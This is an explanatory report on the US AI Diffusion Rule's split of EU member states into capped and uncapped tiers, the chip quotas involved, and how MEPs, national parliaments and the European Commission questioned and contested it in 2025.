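# European Parliament questions on the US AI Diffusion Rule's division of EU member states

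## How the January 2025 rule divided the European Union

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that set country-by-country limits on sales of the most powerful chips used for artificial intelligence (AI). The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. Buyers in ten European Union (EU) member states could continue to purchase the chips almost without restriction, while the other seventeen states faced a cap. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) raised this division with the European Commission, the EU's executive, which conducts trade policy for all twenty-seven states.

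The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) as an interim final rule. The rule took effect at once, while BIS still accepted comments. BIS published the full text two days later in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, as document 2025-00636. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and some security requirements for data centres were not due until January 2026. BIS never enforced the limits. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau announced two days before the May date that it would rescind them.

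The rule's stated purpose was to keep the most advanced AI models, and the chips needed to train them, away from "countries of concern", above all China. Washington had restricted direct sales to China since October 2022. BIS was now worried about indirect sales, since Chinese companies had reportedly bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no control applied. Training a leading model takes a very large cluster of chips, so the agency reasoned that it could limit who trains such models by limiting how many chips reach any one place. It saw some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer was a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. The rule also had a commercial aim. The White House fact sheet released with it, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called it essential that the world's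 AI run "on American rails".

### The list in Supplement No. 5

The rule divides EU member states by whether they appear on a list, paragraph (a) of Supplement No. 5 to Part 740 of the US Export Administration Regulations. The list names the United States and eighteen other destinations, which became known as Tier 1. Ten are EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The word "tiers" comes from commentators and does not appear in the rule. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a world divided into three tiers.

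Tier 2 consists of every country that is neither in Supplement No. 5 nor among the arms-embargoed destinations, including China, for which BIS already presumed that it would refuse a licence. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the seventeen EU member states in Tier 2: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal and Luxembourg.

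BIS gives two criteria in the rule's preamble for choosing the listed countries. The government had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and the country had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. BIS set no threshold for either criterion and did not apply them to any country by name. When it refers to the same list again to justify an exception for AI models, it changes the second criterion, requiring only that the ecosystem favour uses with significant economic benefits. It is hard to see how that wording separates Spain, which is listed, from Austria or Luxembourg, which are not.

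The division between tiers follows the date of accession fairly closely. All thirteen states that joined the EU in 2004 or later were placed in Tier 2, along with Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. The division does not follow NATO membership, since Ireland, which is outside NATO, was placed in Tier 1 and Poland and the Baltic states were not. The Polish Institute of International Affairs analysis *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) called the classification unclear and the omission of so many EU countries from Tier 1 questionable.

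### What a Tier 2 country could buy

Earlier controls had required a licence for particular groups of countries, and for companies from China and other embargoed destinations wherever they operated. The new rule required a licence worldwide, but removed most of the burden through exceptions. A company in Tier 1 could buy without a licence or a cap after certifying once that it would observe certain conditions. Tier 2 buyers had several narrower routes.

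BIS measured them in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Here MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. Manufacturers' data sheets already count each of these as two operations, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. The relevant chip in January 2025 was Nvidia's H100, then the most common one for training AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* gives a speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for its successor, the H200, and hence a TPP of 15,832. The figure holds for the H100 too, because the two chips have the same processing performance, as IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* notes. The country cap, the amount that ordinary licences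 could bring into one Tier 2 country from 2025 to 2027, was 790 million TPP:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

The White House and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) both rounded this to 50,000. The paper adds that weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count. The same division converts the other limits into numbers of chips.

| Route for a Tier 2 country | Limit in the rule | In H100 chips |
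|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year | about 1,700 |
| Country cap | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | about 49,900 |
| Country cap after an agreement with Washington | up to 1,580 million TPP | up to about 99,800 |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company and country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to about 319,900 |
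| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country, 25% outside Tier 1 altogether | depends on the company |

Small orders needed no licence and, according to the White House, did not count against the cap. The administration had universities, hospitals and research organisations in mind, and expected the exemption to cover the overwhelming majority of orders. The goods had to go directly to the final owner, not through a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that it was still within its yearly allowance. PISM asked whether anything stopped a buyer from setting up shell companies to place many small orders. BIS counted purchases at the level of the ultimate parent company, which addresses the simplest version of this but does little against shells that hide their owner.

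For anything larger, the exporter applied for a licence and attached a firm purchase order. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap and refuse applications after that. Every Tier 2 country had the same cap, so Malta, with roughly half a million people, had the same allowance as Poland, with more than 36 million. The cap applied to installed chips, so a chip that failed or left the country no longer counted towards it. A government could have its cap raised by up to 100% if it gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The White House said these arrangements would align a country's policies on export control, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The rule reserved paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 5 for such countries, and the paragraph was empty in January 2025.

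Validated end users, which were data-centre companies that BIS had vetted in advance, could buy far more chips. A company from any country outside the embargoed group could seek national status, which covered one country at a time. Its quota in 2027 would be more than six times the cap of the country where it operated. Its chips would not count towards that cap, and several such companies could operate in the same country, so the cap limited only buyers BIS had not vetted. But vetting was demanding. An applicant had to report its chips twice a year, open its records and sites to US reviewers, normally disclose its customers, and show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from China. BIS also left it unclear whether the applicant's government had to be involved. Washington "may" first seek assurances from that government under the rule's main provision, but the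 guidelines annexed to the rule make an arrangement between the two governments a condition.

Only companies with headquarters in Tier 1 could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere under one authorisation, within the percentage limits in the table. A French cloud company could have used a single approval for sites in Poland, Portugal and Greece, while a Polish competitor would have needed a separate national authorisation for each country.

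BIS deliberately set the national quotas to correspond to clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind the size it thought necessary for training the most advanced models. The rule also controlled model weights, the numerical values that a model acquires in training and needs to work. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished ("closed") model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless a published model was already as capable. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 countries were exempt if they met security conditions, while BIS would by default refuse licences for companies headquartered elsewhere. Validated end users also needed the agency's permission to train such a model outside Tier 1. The rule did not control published weights, and customers everywhere could still use closed models over the internet.

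### Poland's tenth

Poland is the best-documented case of how soon these limits might hurt a member state. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy minister for digital affairs, said the country was using less than 10% of the new limit (Notes from Poland, 2025). He thought the cap would not halt Polish AI development in 2025 or 2026 but was a long-term problem. PISM put the Polish stock at around 5,000 advanced chips, mostly in universities and research centres. That is about a tenth of the 49,900 allowed.

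The comparison makes Poland's position look slightly tighter than it was. BIS did not count chips delivered before 2025, so the existing 5,000 did not reduce Poland's allowance. A single Polish university could also have acquired about 5,100 chips, roughly as many as the whole country had at the start, by buying its full exempt quota in each of the three years, and none of them would have counted toward the cap.

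The long-term complaint is better supported. PISM thought that 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective model at the time, but would not be enough for private companies to build leading ones later. The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski of the University of Warsaw wrote that countries in the second group should forget about developing their own superintelligence. BIS made a similar point less bluntly in the preamble, writing that buyers under the cap could develop any model short of the frontier.

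### Re-export and headquarters

A Polish company could not legally avoid the cap on Poland by ordering chips from a dealer in Germany, because US export law applies to the goods wherever they go. Shipping a controlled chip from one foreign country to another is a re-export and needs US authorisation, just as the original export did. This also applies to many chips that have never been in the United States, because US law covers chips that foreign factories make with certain US technology, software or equipment. The new rule extended that coverage to shipments bound for any country.

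Tier 1 buyers had to help enforce the rule. Before its first delivery under the exception, a German company would have had to sign a statement that it would not pass the chips on, without BIS authorisation, to any company located or headquartered outside the listed countries. It would also have had to promise not to rent computing power to such companies for training the most advanced closed models. A sale from Munich to Prague thus came under American licensing law, although both cities are in the EU's single market, where goods move freely between member states. This became the centre of the EU's complaint.

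To use the Tier 1 exception for chips, a company needed both its premises and its ultimate parent's headquarters in listed countries. An Austrian group's subsidiary in Munich did not qualify, even if its chips never left Germany, and neither did a German company's data centre in Warsaw. Either could apply for a licence, but the rule was ambiguous about how BIS would treat the application, because two clauses covered both companies. One granted a presumption of approval if the destination or the headquarters was in a listed country, and the next applied the country cap if either was outside the list.

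### How MEPs question the Commission

The European Parliament could make the Commission explain its response to the American regulation, though it had no power over the regulation itself. The EU treaties oblige the Commission to reply to questions from Parliament and its members. Any MEP can send a written question. Parliament's Rules of Procedure give the Commission six weeks to answer, or three if the MEP marks the question as a priority, and Parliament publishes both question and answer. A committee, a political group or at least one-twentieth of all MEPs can table an oral question, and Parliament's leadership decides whether it goes on the agenda. A commissioner answers in the full chamber, followed by a debate that may end in a vote on a resolution. Committees can also invite commissioners or officials to answer questions at a meeting, with no fixed deadline and often no written reply.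 For the AI Diffusion Rule, Parliament scheduled an oral question with debate for 11 February 2025, without a resolution.

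## What MEPs asked and what the Commission answered, January to May 2025

MEPs heard Poland's complaint about the rule before they questioned the Commission about it in the full chamber. Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, in the first half of 2025. On 28 and 29 January, Dariusz Standerski, the deputy digital minister who had put Poland's use of chips at under a tenth of the cap, appeared before the committees on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) and on Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). He told them that the American decision was arbitrary and had no basis in substance, according to his later report to the speaker of the lower house of the Polish parliament (Standerski, 2025). ITRE also raised the matter in plenary through oral question O-000001/2025 (procedure 2025/2539(RSP)).

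### The oral question of 11 February

Borys Budka put the question for ITRE in Strasbourg at about 6 p.m. on 11 February. He belongs to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, and comes from a capped country, but he was speaking for a committee with members from both tiers. Trump's tariff threats were at the top of most groups' agenda for the session, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs to hold wide-ranging debates on transatlantic relations*. FASI's *Plenary session of 2025-02-11* (2025) shows that the sitting had opened at nine that morning with a debate on "a new trade era". By then the administration that wrote the rule had left office, and its successor was threatening new measures.

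According to the European Parliament briefing for the debate, the committee's premise was that the US decision challenged the working of the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI by sorting member states into tiers. Budka added that it undermined the common commercial policy, the trade policy that the EU conducts for all its members, according to a translation of his speech on the website of a small German party, the Partei des Fortschritts. The questions that followed were all about what the EU would do at home, and none concerned what the Commission was telling Washington or what it hoped to get.

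He first asked how the American measures affected the Chips Act, the 2023 law meant to build up the EU's own chip industry, and in particular its third pillar, which covers monitoring of the chip supply and crisis response. He also asked what adjustments the Commission was considering. The third pillar may not have helped much, because it deals with shortages, and a buyer in Prague or Athens who reached the cap would have lacked an American licence, which no EU crisis measure could supply. The same question covered the AI Factories, the EU-backed centres that give researchers and companies access to AI supercomputers. These were more directly linked to the rule, since their supercomputers need the chips it controlled.

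Budka then asked how the Commission would soften the effects on the capped states and on European technology overall. The rule offered Tier 2 countries some relief, but each government had to negotiate its own higher cap with Washington, and each company had to apply for validated status. If the Commission had encouraged seventeen governments to seek separate terms, it would have weakened the common policy Budka was invoking in his complaint.

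Sharing computers across borders was a less awkward remedy, and Poland was already doing it for other reasons. Five days after the debate, Standerski (2025) wrote in reply to a member of the Polish parliament that the science ministry was putting €10 million into LUMI AI, a supercomputer project in Finland due for completion in 2026. Chips installed in Finland would not have counted towards Poland's cap. Sharing would have suited university researchers better than a Polish company that wanted its own data centre.

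Budka then asked what the Commission was doing to speed up the manufacture of AI chips in the EU and reduce dependence on outside suppliers. He noted that the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's new economic strategy, contained only limited references to semiconductors, and asked whether the Commission was considering updating the Chips Act to bring in more investment. Michał Kobosko, another Polish MEP, similarly said that Europe had a lot to do to speed up AI development. Poland Insight's *Europe announces massive investments in artificial intelligence* presented his remarks alongside the American restrictions and the EU's plans for AI "gigafactories". New chip plants would have done little for the capped states in the short run, because the cap covered 2025 to 2027 and a plant for advanced chips takes years to build.

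Finally, Budka asked whether the Commission would bring forward a recently announced European centre for AI research and, if so, how and when. This question is only loosely connected to export controls.

No resolution followed the debate, so the committee's criticisms never became a position of Parliament as a whole, and MEPs from the ten unrestricted countries did not have to vote on them.

### The trade committee on 19 February

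On 19 February, eight days after the oral question, the Committee on International Trade (INTA) took up what the question had left out. Leopoldo Rubinacci, deputy director-general of the Commission's trade department, attended the meeting. Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy for responding* describes a discussion mostly about tariffs, with a separate exchange on the chips.

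Several members were surprised, and some annoyed, that the Commission did not know more about why the restrictions treated member states differently. Rubinacci replied, "The United States has simply not given us an explanation for their choice." He said the Commission had asked.

His answer was fair, except that BIS had published its two general criteria in the rule's preamble. It had not shown how Austria or Poland failed them. According to Standerski, US embassy staff could not say which factors had kept Poland out of the first group when they met at the Polish foreign ministry on 14 January, the day after the rule came out. Two separate approaches to the American side had therefore produced no reasons for individual countries. Washington may still have had such reasons, but without them the Commission had nothing specific to rebut and could hardly offer to fix a weakness in, for example,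 Portuguese or Czech export controls.

Members also asked what would happen next. Rubinacci replied that the Commission was seeking a negotiated settlement, and noted that the limits would not take effect until mid-May, which was three months away. But talks with the EU were on hold while the US departments waited for a decision on AI policy.

Rubinacci told the committee little more about tariffs than he had about chips. Agence Europe reports that members asked several times about the anti-coercion instrument, an EU law that allows countermeasures against a country that uses economic pressure to force a policy change. Rubinacci said it was too early to say whether or how the Commission would use it. Željana Zovko, a Croatian member of the EPP, complained of a "lack of strategic planning" in the Commission's handling of the tariff threats and wanted a concrete roadmap for the coming weeks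 and months. The same complaint could equally have been made about chips, since in both cases the Commission preferred negotiation and would not discuss what it might do if negotiation failed.

### Questions in Warsaw, Athens and Luxembourg

Members of national parliaments in three capped countries had raised the rule with their own governments earlier, between 20 and 24 January. Those governments could speak to Washington directly and to the Commission as members of the Council. Some of their replies contain more detail about the Commission's activity than Rubinacci gave INTA.

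Three of the questions came from Poland, and Standerski answered all of them. Aleksandra Uznańska-Wiśniewska, of the governing Civic Coalition, asked in interpellation 7458 whether the Americans had consulted Poland beforehand. Standerski wrote on 9 March that the digital ministry had no information that they had done so. She also asked what the ministry had done to get the limit raised from 50,000 to 100,000 chips a year, and he replied with a list of meetings. The limit actually covered three years together, not a single year.

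Her third and most pointed question was whether the ministry had prepared any system of control and transparency that it could show the Americans as a guarantee, since a higher cap depended on such assurances. Standerski answered this together with her fourth question, about further steps. He described continuing talks and a Polish submission to the American consultation by 15 May, but did not say whether any system of control existed or was in preparation. The timing of the submission was also unpromising, because exporters were to start complying on 15 May.

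In interpellation 7487, Krzysztof Szczucki, of the opposition party Law and Justice, asked whether the limits might stem from Poland's failure to pass a new law on its national cybersecurity system, and the resulting failure to exclude "high-risk suppliers". Standerski (2025) answered on 2 March by defending Polish cybersecurity, citing a programme worth 1.5 billion złoty for local government, a fund of 355 million złoty for specialists in 2025, and close work with the American intelligence and cyber agencies. He did not say whether the missing law had anything to do with the cap. Szczucki's theory is possible, but neither of BIS's published criteria mentions telecoms suppliers or cybersecurity legislation, and his question offered no evidence from the American side.

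Maciej Małecki, from the same party, asked in interpellation 7585 why the government had not prevented the restrictions, which he described as a demotion of Poland to the technological periphery of Europe. Standerski replied that Poland was a close and credible partner of the United States and that its inclusion in the restrictions was incomprehensible, but he did not explain what the government had done before 13 January. The rest of his reply was mostly about domestic plans, including about 200 million złoty in the 2026 budget to develop more computing centres into AI Factories. He numbered his answers to match Małecki's points but skipped the fourth.

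The Polish replies show the government seeking both a national and an EU-wide solution. On 16 January, Polish officials told Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, that Washington should change the decision in Poland's favour. The Americans suggested that they might review it for Poland, but gave no details. On 28 January, as Council presidency, Poland adopted a position that criticised the unequal treatment of member states and urged the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service to seek an end to the restrictions for the whole Union. It was natural for Poland to try both, but a change for Poland alone would have left sixteen other countries under the cap, with one fewer large state to argue for them.

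Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Standerski on 16 January that she had telephoned Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, to protest and to ask for Tier 1 treatment for every member state. By 6 February the Commission had collected written positions from national governments, including Poland's, and had said it would raise the matter with the new administration. Both Standerski and the earlier reply to Szczucki wrongly place Luxembourg in the unrestricted group; it was one of the seventeen restricted member states.

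On 21 January, Laurent Mosar, a Luxembourg deputy from the Christian Social People's Party, gave notice of question 171 to the prime minister, who belongs to the same party. His one-sentence notice contains only the subject of the question, the American decision to limit exports of "AI chips" to certain European countries (Mosar, 2025).

The Greek question was the most concrete of the five. Giannis Oikonomou, of the governing New Democracy party, tabled question 2790, *Possible risks for Greece from restrictions on exports of AI microchips* (Oikonomou, 2025), on the same day. Greece was to host one of the first AI Factories, with construction due to begin in March 2025. Oikonomou asked whether the government had assessed the danger to the project and what it would do, with the United States and within the EU, to keep the supply of chips open.

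Two ministers replied. The development minister, Takis Theodorikakos (2025), wrote in *Reply to Question 2790* on 18 February that the matter lay outside his ministry's remit. Dimitris Papastergiou (2025) answered for the digital ministry in *Reply to Question 2790 from the deputy G. Oikonomou* on 10 March, the month in which construction was to start. He reported that Greece's ambassador to the EU had objected at a meeting of member states' ambassadors on 17 January that the measures damaged the single market and created difficulties for a number of countries. He said Greece would keep pressing the Commission for equal treatment. He did not mention the AI Factory, so he left Oikonomou's first question unanswered.

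An assessment would not have been hard to start. Small orders needed no licence, and BIS would review larger ones with a presumption of approval until Greece reached its cap. The risk to a single supercomputer therefore depended on its size and on how many chips other Greek buyers wanted. In 2025 that risk was probably small, and delay and paperwork were more likely than refusal.

Papastergiou added that the Commission planned to submit comments to the US consultation and had asked member states to contribute. He wrote that Greece "will" do so. According to Standerski, governments had sent in their positions more than a month earlier. Either Greece was late or the Commission had made two requests, one for its talks with Washington and one for the formal comments.

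### The letter of March 2025

In late March MEPs returned to the EU's own chip industry, which had taken up much of Budka's speech. Fifty-four MEPs from three large political groups wrote to Virkkunen to ask for a new semiconductor support programme that included investment in AI chips, according to Verdict, which drew on a Reuters report. According to MLex's *Propose ambitious follow-up to EU's Chips Act, lawmakers tell Virkkunen* (2025), they wanted more money for research and development, new investment, and a stronger European position in advanced chips. The signatories called the first Chips Act a "good start" but thought that competition over the technology had since intensified, bringing export controls, tariffs and disrupted supply chains.

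Six weeks had passed since Budka asked whether the Commission would update the 2023 act. The Commission had announced five AI-focused investment packages for 2025, but PYMNTS noted that none explicitly dealt with semiconductors, and the signatories objected to the omission. They also complained that the act was progressing slowly. It had stimulated some investment but had not attracted the makers of the most advanced chips, and Intel had shelved a large factory planned for Germany.

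It is unclear how far the AI Diffusion Rule prompted the letter. The MEPs wrote that Europe "cannot take continued access to advanced technologies for granted", and for seventeen member states the rule was the clearest recent example of that risk. But the European Semiconductor Industry Association had already called for a "Chips Act 2.0" in September 2024, four months before the rule, along with faster aid and fewer export restrictions, according to Verdict. European chip companies had also made a similar appeal the week before the MEPs did. The rule gave the campaign for a second Chips Act a new argument and probably some new supporters.

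The signatories also wanted to protect European industry from "extraterritoriality", the reach of one country's law into others. The programme they asked for would not have been enough to do this, because a new plant in Germany that relied on certain US technology or equipment could still have needed American permission to ship a powerful AI chip to a customer in Poland.

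## The EU's case to Washington: the single market and economic security

The Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day the rule came out, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission concerned about restrictions announced by Joe Biden*. In their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, Virkkunen and Šefčovič, the commissioner for trade and economic security, expressed concern about limits on chips for "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that unlimited sales to the EU served America's own economic and security interests. They wrote that the EU cooperated closely with the United States on security and was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already told the Biden administration of their concerns and looked forward to working with its successor.

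The statement does not mention the single market, but Virkkunen raised it in her telephone call to Raimondo. According to Standerski, she said that discrimination between member states was incompatible with single-market principles and would hamper efforts to build safe and trustworthy AI in Europe.

The Commission needed both arguments because the single market was only a reason to treat all twenty-seven states alike, which BIS could also have done by moving Germany and France down to Tier 2. Only the claim that the EU was a reliable partner supported Tier 1 for everyone. A downgrade was plausible. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European confederation of AI laboratories, warned that the Trump administration might extend the restrictions to exempt countries such as Germany, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025).

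### Collecting comments for BIS

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Science|Business that the Commission would spend the coming weeks consulting member states and industry. It would then assess the rule's impact and send its comments to the US government.

Poland, which held the Council presidency, worked on a common position among the governments. Its foreign ministry briefed a network of digital diplomats on the rule on 21 January. The main conclusions were that the rule sent the wrong political signal about transatlantic cooperation and that Europe had to stay united on trade. Standerski wrote that a week later the presidency added to its position that the rule broke up the EU as a single trading bloc and set a dangerous precedent.

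On 11 February, five days after governments had sent in their national positions, *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reported that the Commission was trying to coordinate a single response. The Commission wanted changes before the rule took effect in mid-May, and it had asked governments to keep it informed of their own talks with Washington. Poland had already held such talks. It had discussed its position with the State Department, and a Polish deputy minister had met a US Commerce Department official on 22 January.

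Šefčovič travelled to Washington the following week. In *EU Trade Chief Plans Washington Visit Next Week*, Thomas expected him to meet Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the nominee for trade representative. New American tariffs on steel and aluminium were the pressing subject. Rubinacci told MEPs during the visit that talks on chips were on hold, so Šefčovič probably made little progress on chips.

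It is not known whether the EU filed its comments or what they said. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) docket had 67 comments early on 16 May, just after the deadline, but that total does not show who wrote them. The Commission may have run out of time, since BIS announced the rescission two days before comments were due. Statements by Commission officials, and the positions that governments and trade associations published, give a fair idea of the case the Commission would have made.

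### One market with two tiers

The single-market argument is that the AI Diffusion Rule in effect restored a border that the member states had removed. Goods move freely within the EU, so a company can take a server from Germany to Austria without a customs check or a duty. The EU also has a common commercial policy, so other countries normally treat it as one territory when they sell it goods. The rule gave neighbouring parts of that territory a different legal status, and a chip sold freely to Germany needed further American permission to continue to Austria.

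Davies, in *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*, used Germany and Austria to ask whether the importer would have to apply for a licence in Austria. It would not, because Washington would issue the licence. Suppose a manufacturer in Munich buys 250 servers, each with eight H100 chips, without a licence under the Tier 1 exception, and later decides to send them to its subsidiary in Linz. EU law treats the transfer as movement within one market, but US law treats it as a re-export, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) lists among the transactions that need a licence. This applies even though the servers stay within one corporate group.

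The size of the shipment does matter:

250 servers × 8 chips × 15,832 TPP = 31,664,000 TPP

This is more than the 26.9 million TPP that one buyer could receive in a year as small orders, so the company would have needed a licence or validated status. The rule's clauses overlapped, and it was unclear whether BIS would have counted the shipment against Austria's cap. If it had, the shipment would have used about 4% of the allowance.

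The company also had ways around the problem. If the subsidiary had ordered 200 servers directly, the order would have totalled about 25.3 million TPP and could have qualified as a small order. The subsidiary could also have used servers in Munich remotely for anything except training the most advanced closed models. For a company of this size, the new border would mostly have meant paperwork and delay. Customs would not have stopped the lorry, so BIS would have had to rely on the company's records and fear of penalties.

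The argument is weak as a legal objection because single-market principles bind the EU and its members, and the United States never agreed to follow them. Virkkunen could show that the rule had effects the EU would not allow a member state to cause, but not that Washington had broken a commitment.

The EU is also less unified in export control than in tariffs. Regulation 2021/821 contains a common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but national authorities issue the licences and governments can add their own controls. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state. An American official could fairly say that judging the risk of diversion from the EU means judging twenty-seven licensing authorities.

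That does not fully justify the division, because most dual-use goods move freely within the EU and national licensing applies mainly to goods leaving it. A smuggler could buy chips in a state with strict controls and export them from one with lax ones, so differences between authorities are a reason to worry about the whole market. The promise BIS required of Tier 1 buyers would have restrained honest companies more than smugglers.

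Member states tightened their export controls together that spring. Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) wrote that they had added AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies to the export control list and that this work would promote trust between transatlantic partners. It attributed the planned American limits on Nvidia chips to concern about re-export to third countries. The governments were relying on a joint political declaration and still needed to take further steps to put the goods on the EU's common list. Latvia's foreign minister was due to sign the declaration on 22 May, nine days after BIS announced it would drop the rule.

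### A partner and a customer

Economic security is the EU's term for protecting its economy against dependence, coercion and the leakage of sensitive technology. Virkkunen and Šefčovič argued that the United States would be more secure in this sense if it supplied the whole EU.

NATO membership partly supports the claim. Fourteen of the seventeen capped states belong to the alliance, all except Austria, Cyprus and Malta. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body, complained that BIS had "inexplicably" left more than 20 NATO allies out of Tier 1, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The correct number is 19, still a majority of the alliance's 32 members.

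The Czech Confederation of Industry (2025) had a better argument, drawn from BIS's own practice. In its March 2025 comments, it pointed out that earlier rules on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment had given preferential treatment to NATO members and other trusted partners. It asked BIS to return to its existing country groups, which already reflected security assessments and were familiar to exporters. BIS could have replied that the new rule addressed a different risk, the build-up of enough computing power to train a leading model, but it would then have had to explain why that risk was greater in the Czech Republic than in Spain.

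The European case lacked evidence about enforcement. A reliable military ally may still have too few export inspectors, and the joint statement did not address this. Šefčovič addressed enforcement in November 2026, during a later dispute over an American bill on chipmaking equipment. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) quotes him as calling the EU's export controls "effective" and saying there was "no leakage", which is a sweeping claim about twenty-seven licensing authorities. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that he also said allies must agree on controls with one another, not impose them.

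The EU was a valuable customer, but this gave the Commission little bargaining power. European supercomputers depended entirely on processors from a few American companies, according to Science|Business, and Davies cites an estimate that Nvidia held between 70% and 95% of the market for AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that customers facing caps would turn to other suppliers, even technologically inferior ones. That was unlikely to happen soon. *Biden's AI chip export restrictions give Trump a powerful weapon* (Meyer, 2025) cites Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, who noted that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei could not meet demand even in China.

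Eitel thought the tiers gave Washington leverage, because it could demand concessions in return for a higher cap. Meyer expected those demands to concern the EU's technology laws, while Eitel suggested to Davies that they might concern NATO spending and European peacekeeping in Ukraine. Antonia Hmaidi of Merics, a German institute for research on China, doubted that Trump could use the rule as leverage, because security-minded officials would not accept trading a security measure for commercial favours. She thought tariffs were an easier tool.

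### The American reply

BIS never explained its choice of individual countries, but the rule and its supporters' arguments suggest a serious reply to the EU. That reply starts with the risk that chips would reach China through third countries. The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule for this reason, and its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) calls the rule essential to curbing the smuggling of advanced chips and asks the Trump administration to strengthen it.

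From this point of view, the single market adds to the problem because chips can move unchecked to whichever member state supervises exports least carefully, and the EU has no central licensing authority that can vouch for every state. A cap limits how many chips can leak through any one country, even if its inspectors miss every illegal shipment. The rule also left room for legitimate growth, since vetted companies could exceed the cap and governments could negotiate a higher one. On this view, placing Poland or Portugal in Tier 2 was a way to demand safeguards and did not mean that Washington considered either country hostile.

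This is a good case for security conditions on large purchases, but it does not explain the list. Unnamed sources in DIGITIMES suggested that Washington was worried about some leaders' pro-Russian stances, or about countries close enough to non-allied states to serve as intermediaries. The first explanation might fit Hungary or Slovakia, but neither fits Luxembourg or Portugal. Hmaidi suggested that the excluded countries might have been less advanced in AI, but this has little to do with smuggling. Germany, with no cap and a far larger market, would have offered an intermediary more chips to divert.

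### Supercomputers and the size of the cap

The Commission's most concrete worry was public supercomputers. Regnier said the rule "may potentially have an impact" on existing and future machines in several member states. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, the body through which the EU and its partners buy supercomputers, had commissioned nine by January 2025. Science|Business counted five of them in Tier 2 states: Luxembourg, Czechia, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal. Three more were planned in Greece, Poland and Hungary. Luxembourg and Greece were also each due to host one of the first AI Factories.

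These figures show how much of the EU's programme lay in capped countries, but not how much the caps would have stopped. Machines already running did not count towards the caps. New machines and upgrades were more likely to be affected, and Hoos pointed out that an AI Factory built in 2025 would be outdated within three years. But universities and research organisations could use the exemption for small orders, and PISM judged the short-term consequences minor for Poland, whose stock of chips was small compared with its cap.

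The cap looks much smaller beside the purchases of a large technology company. Microsoft reportedly bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in 2024, according to Davies. One country's cap for three years was about a tenth of that. The seventeen EU caps together came to:

17 × 49,900 ≈ 848,000 chips

The allowance was less than twice what Microsoft bought in one year. It was therefore generous for academic research but tight for any country hoping to attract very large data centres, unless the centres' owners obtained validated status.

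Tier 2 status might also have deterred investors long before a country reached its limit. Polish officials told the US embassy on 14 January that it could make Poland less attractive to investors. PISM expected that limits on how much computing power Tier 1 companies could place in Tier 2 countries would hold back new data centres. Hmaidi made a similar point about Portugal, which was not buying chips for big data centres in 2025 but might be in five years. BIS had set caps only up to 2027, so the long-term harm depended largely on what it did after that.

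### What governments and industry wanted

The foreign ministers of the three Baltic states used mild language. In the three-sentence *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and damage to their national AI ecosystems, and offered to work with the Commission and Washington. They did not explicitly demand Tier 1 status. All three countries border Russia and rely heavily on American military support, which may explain their restraint.

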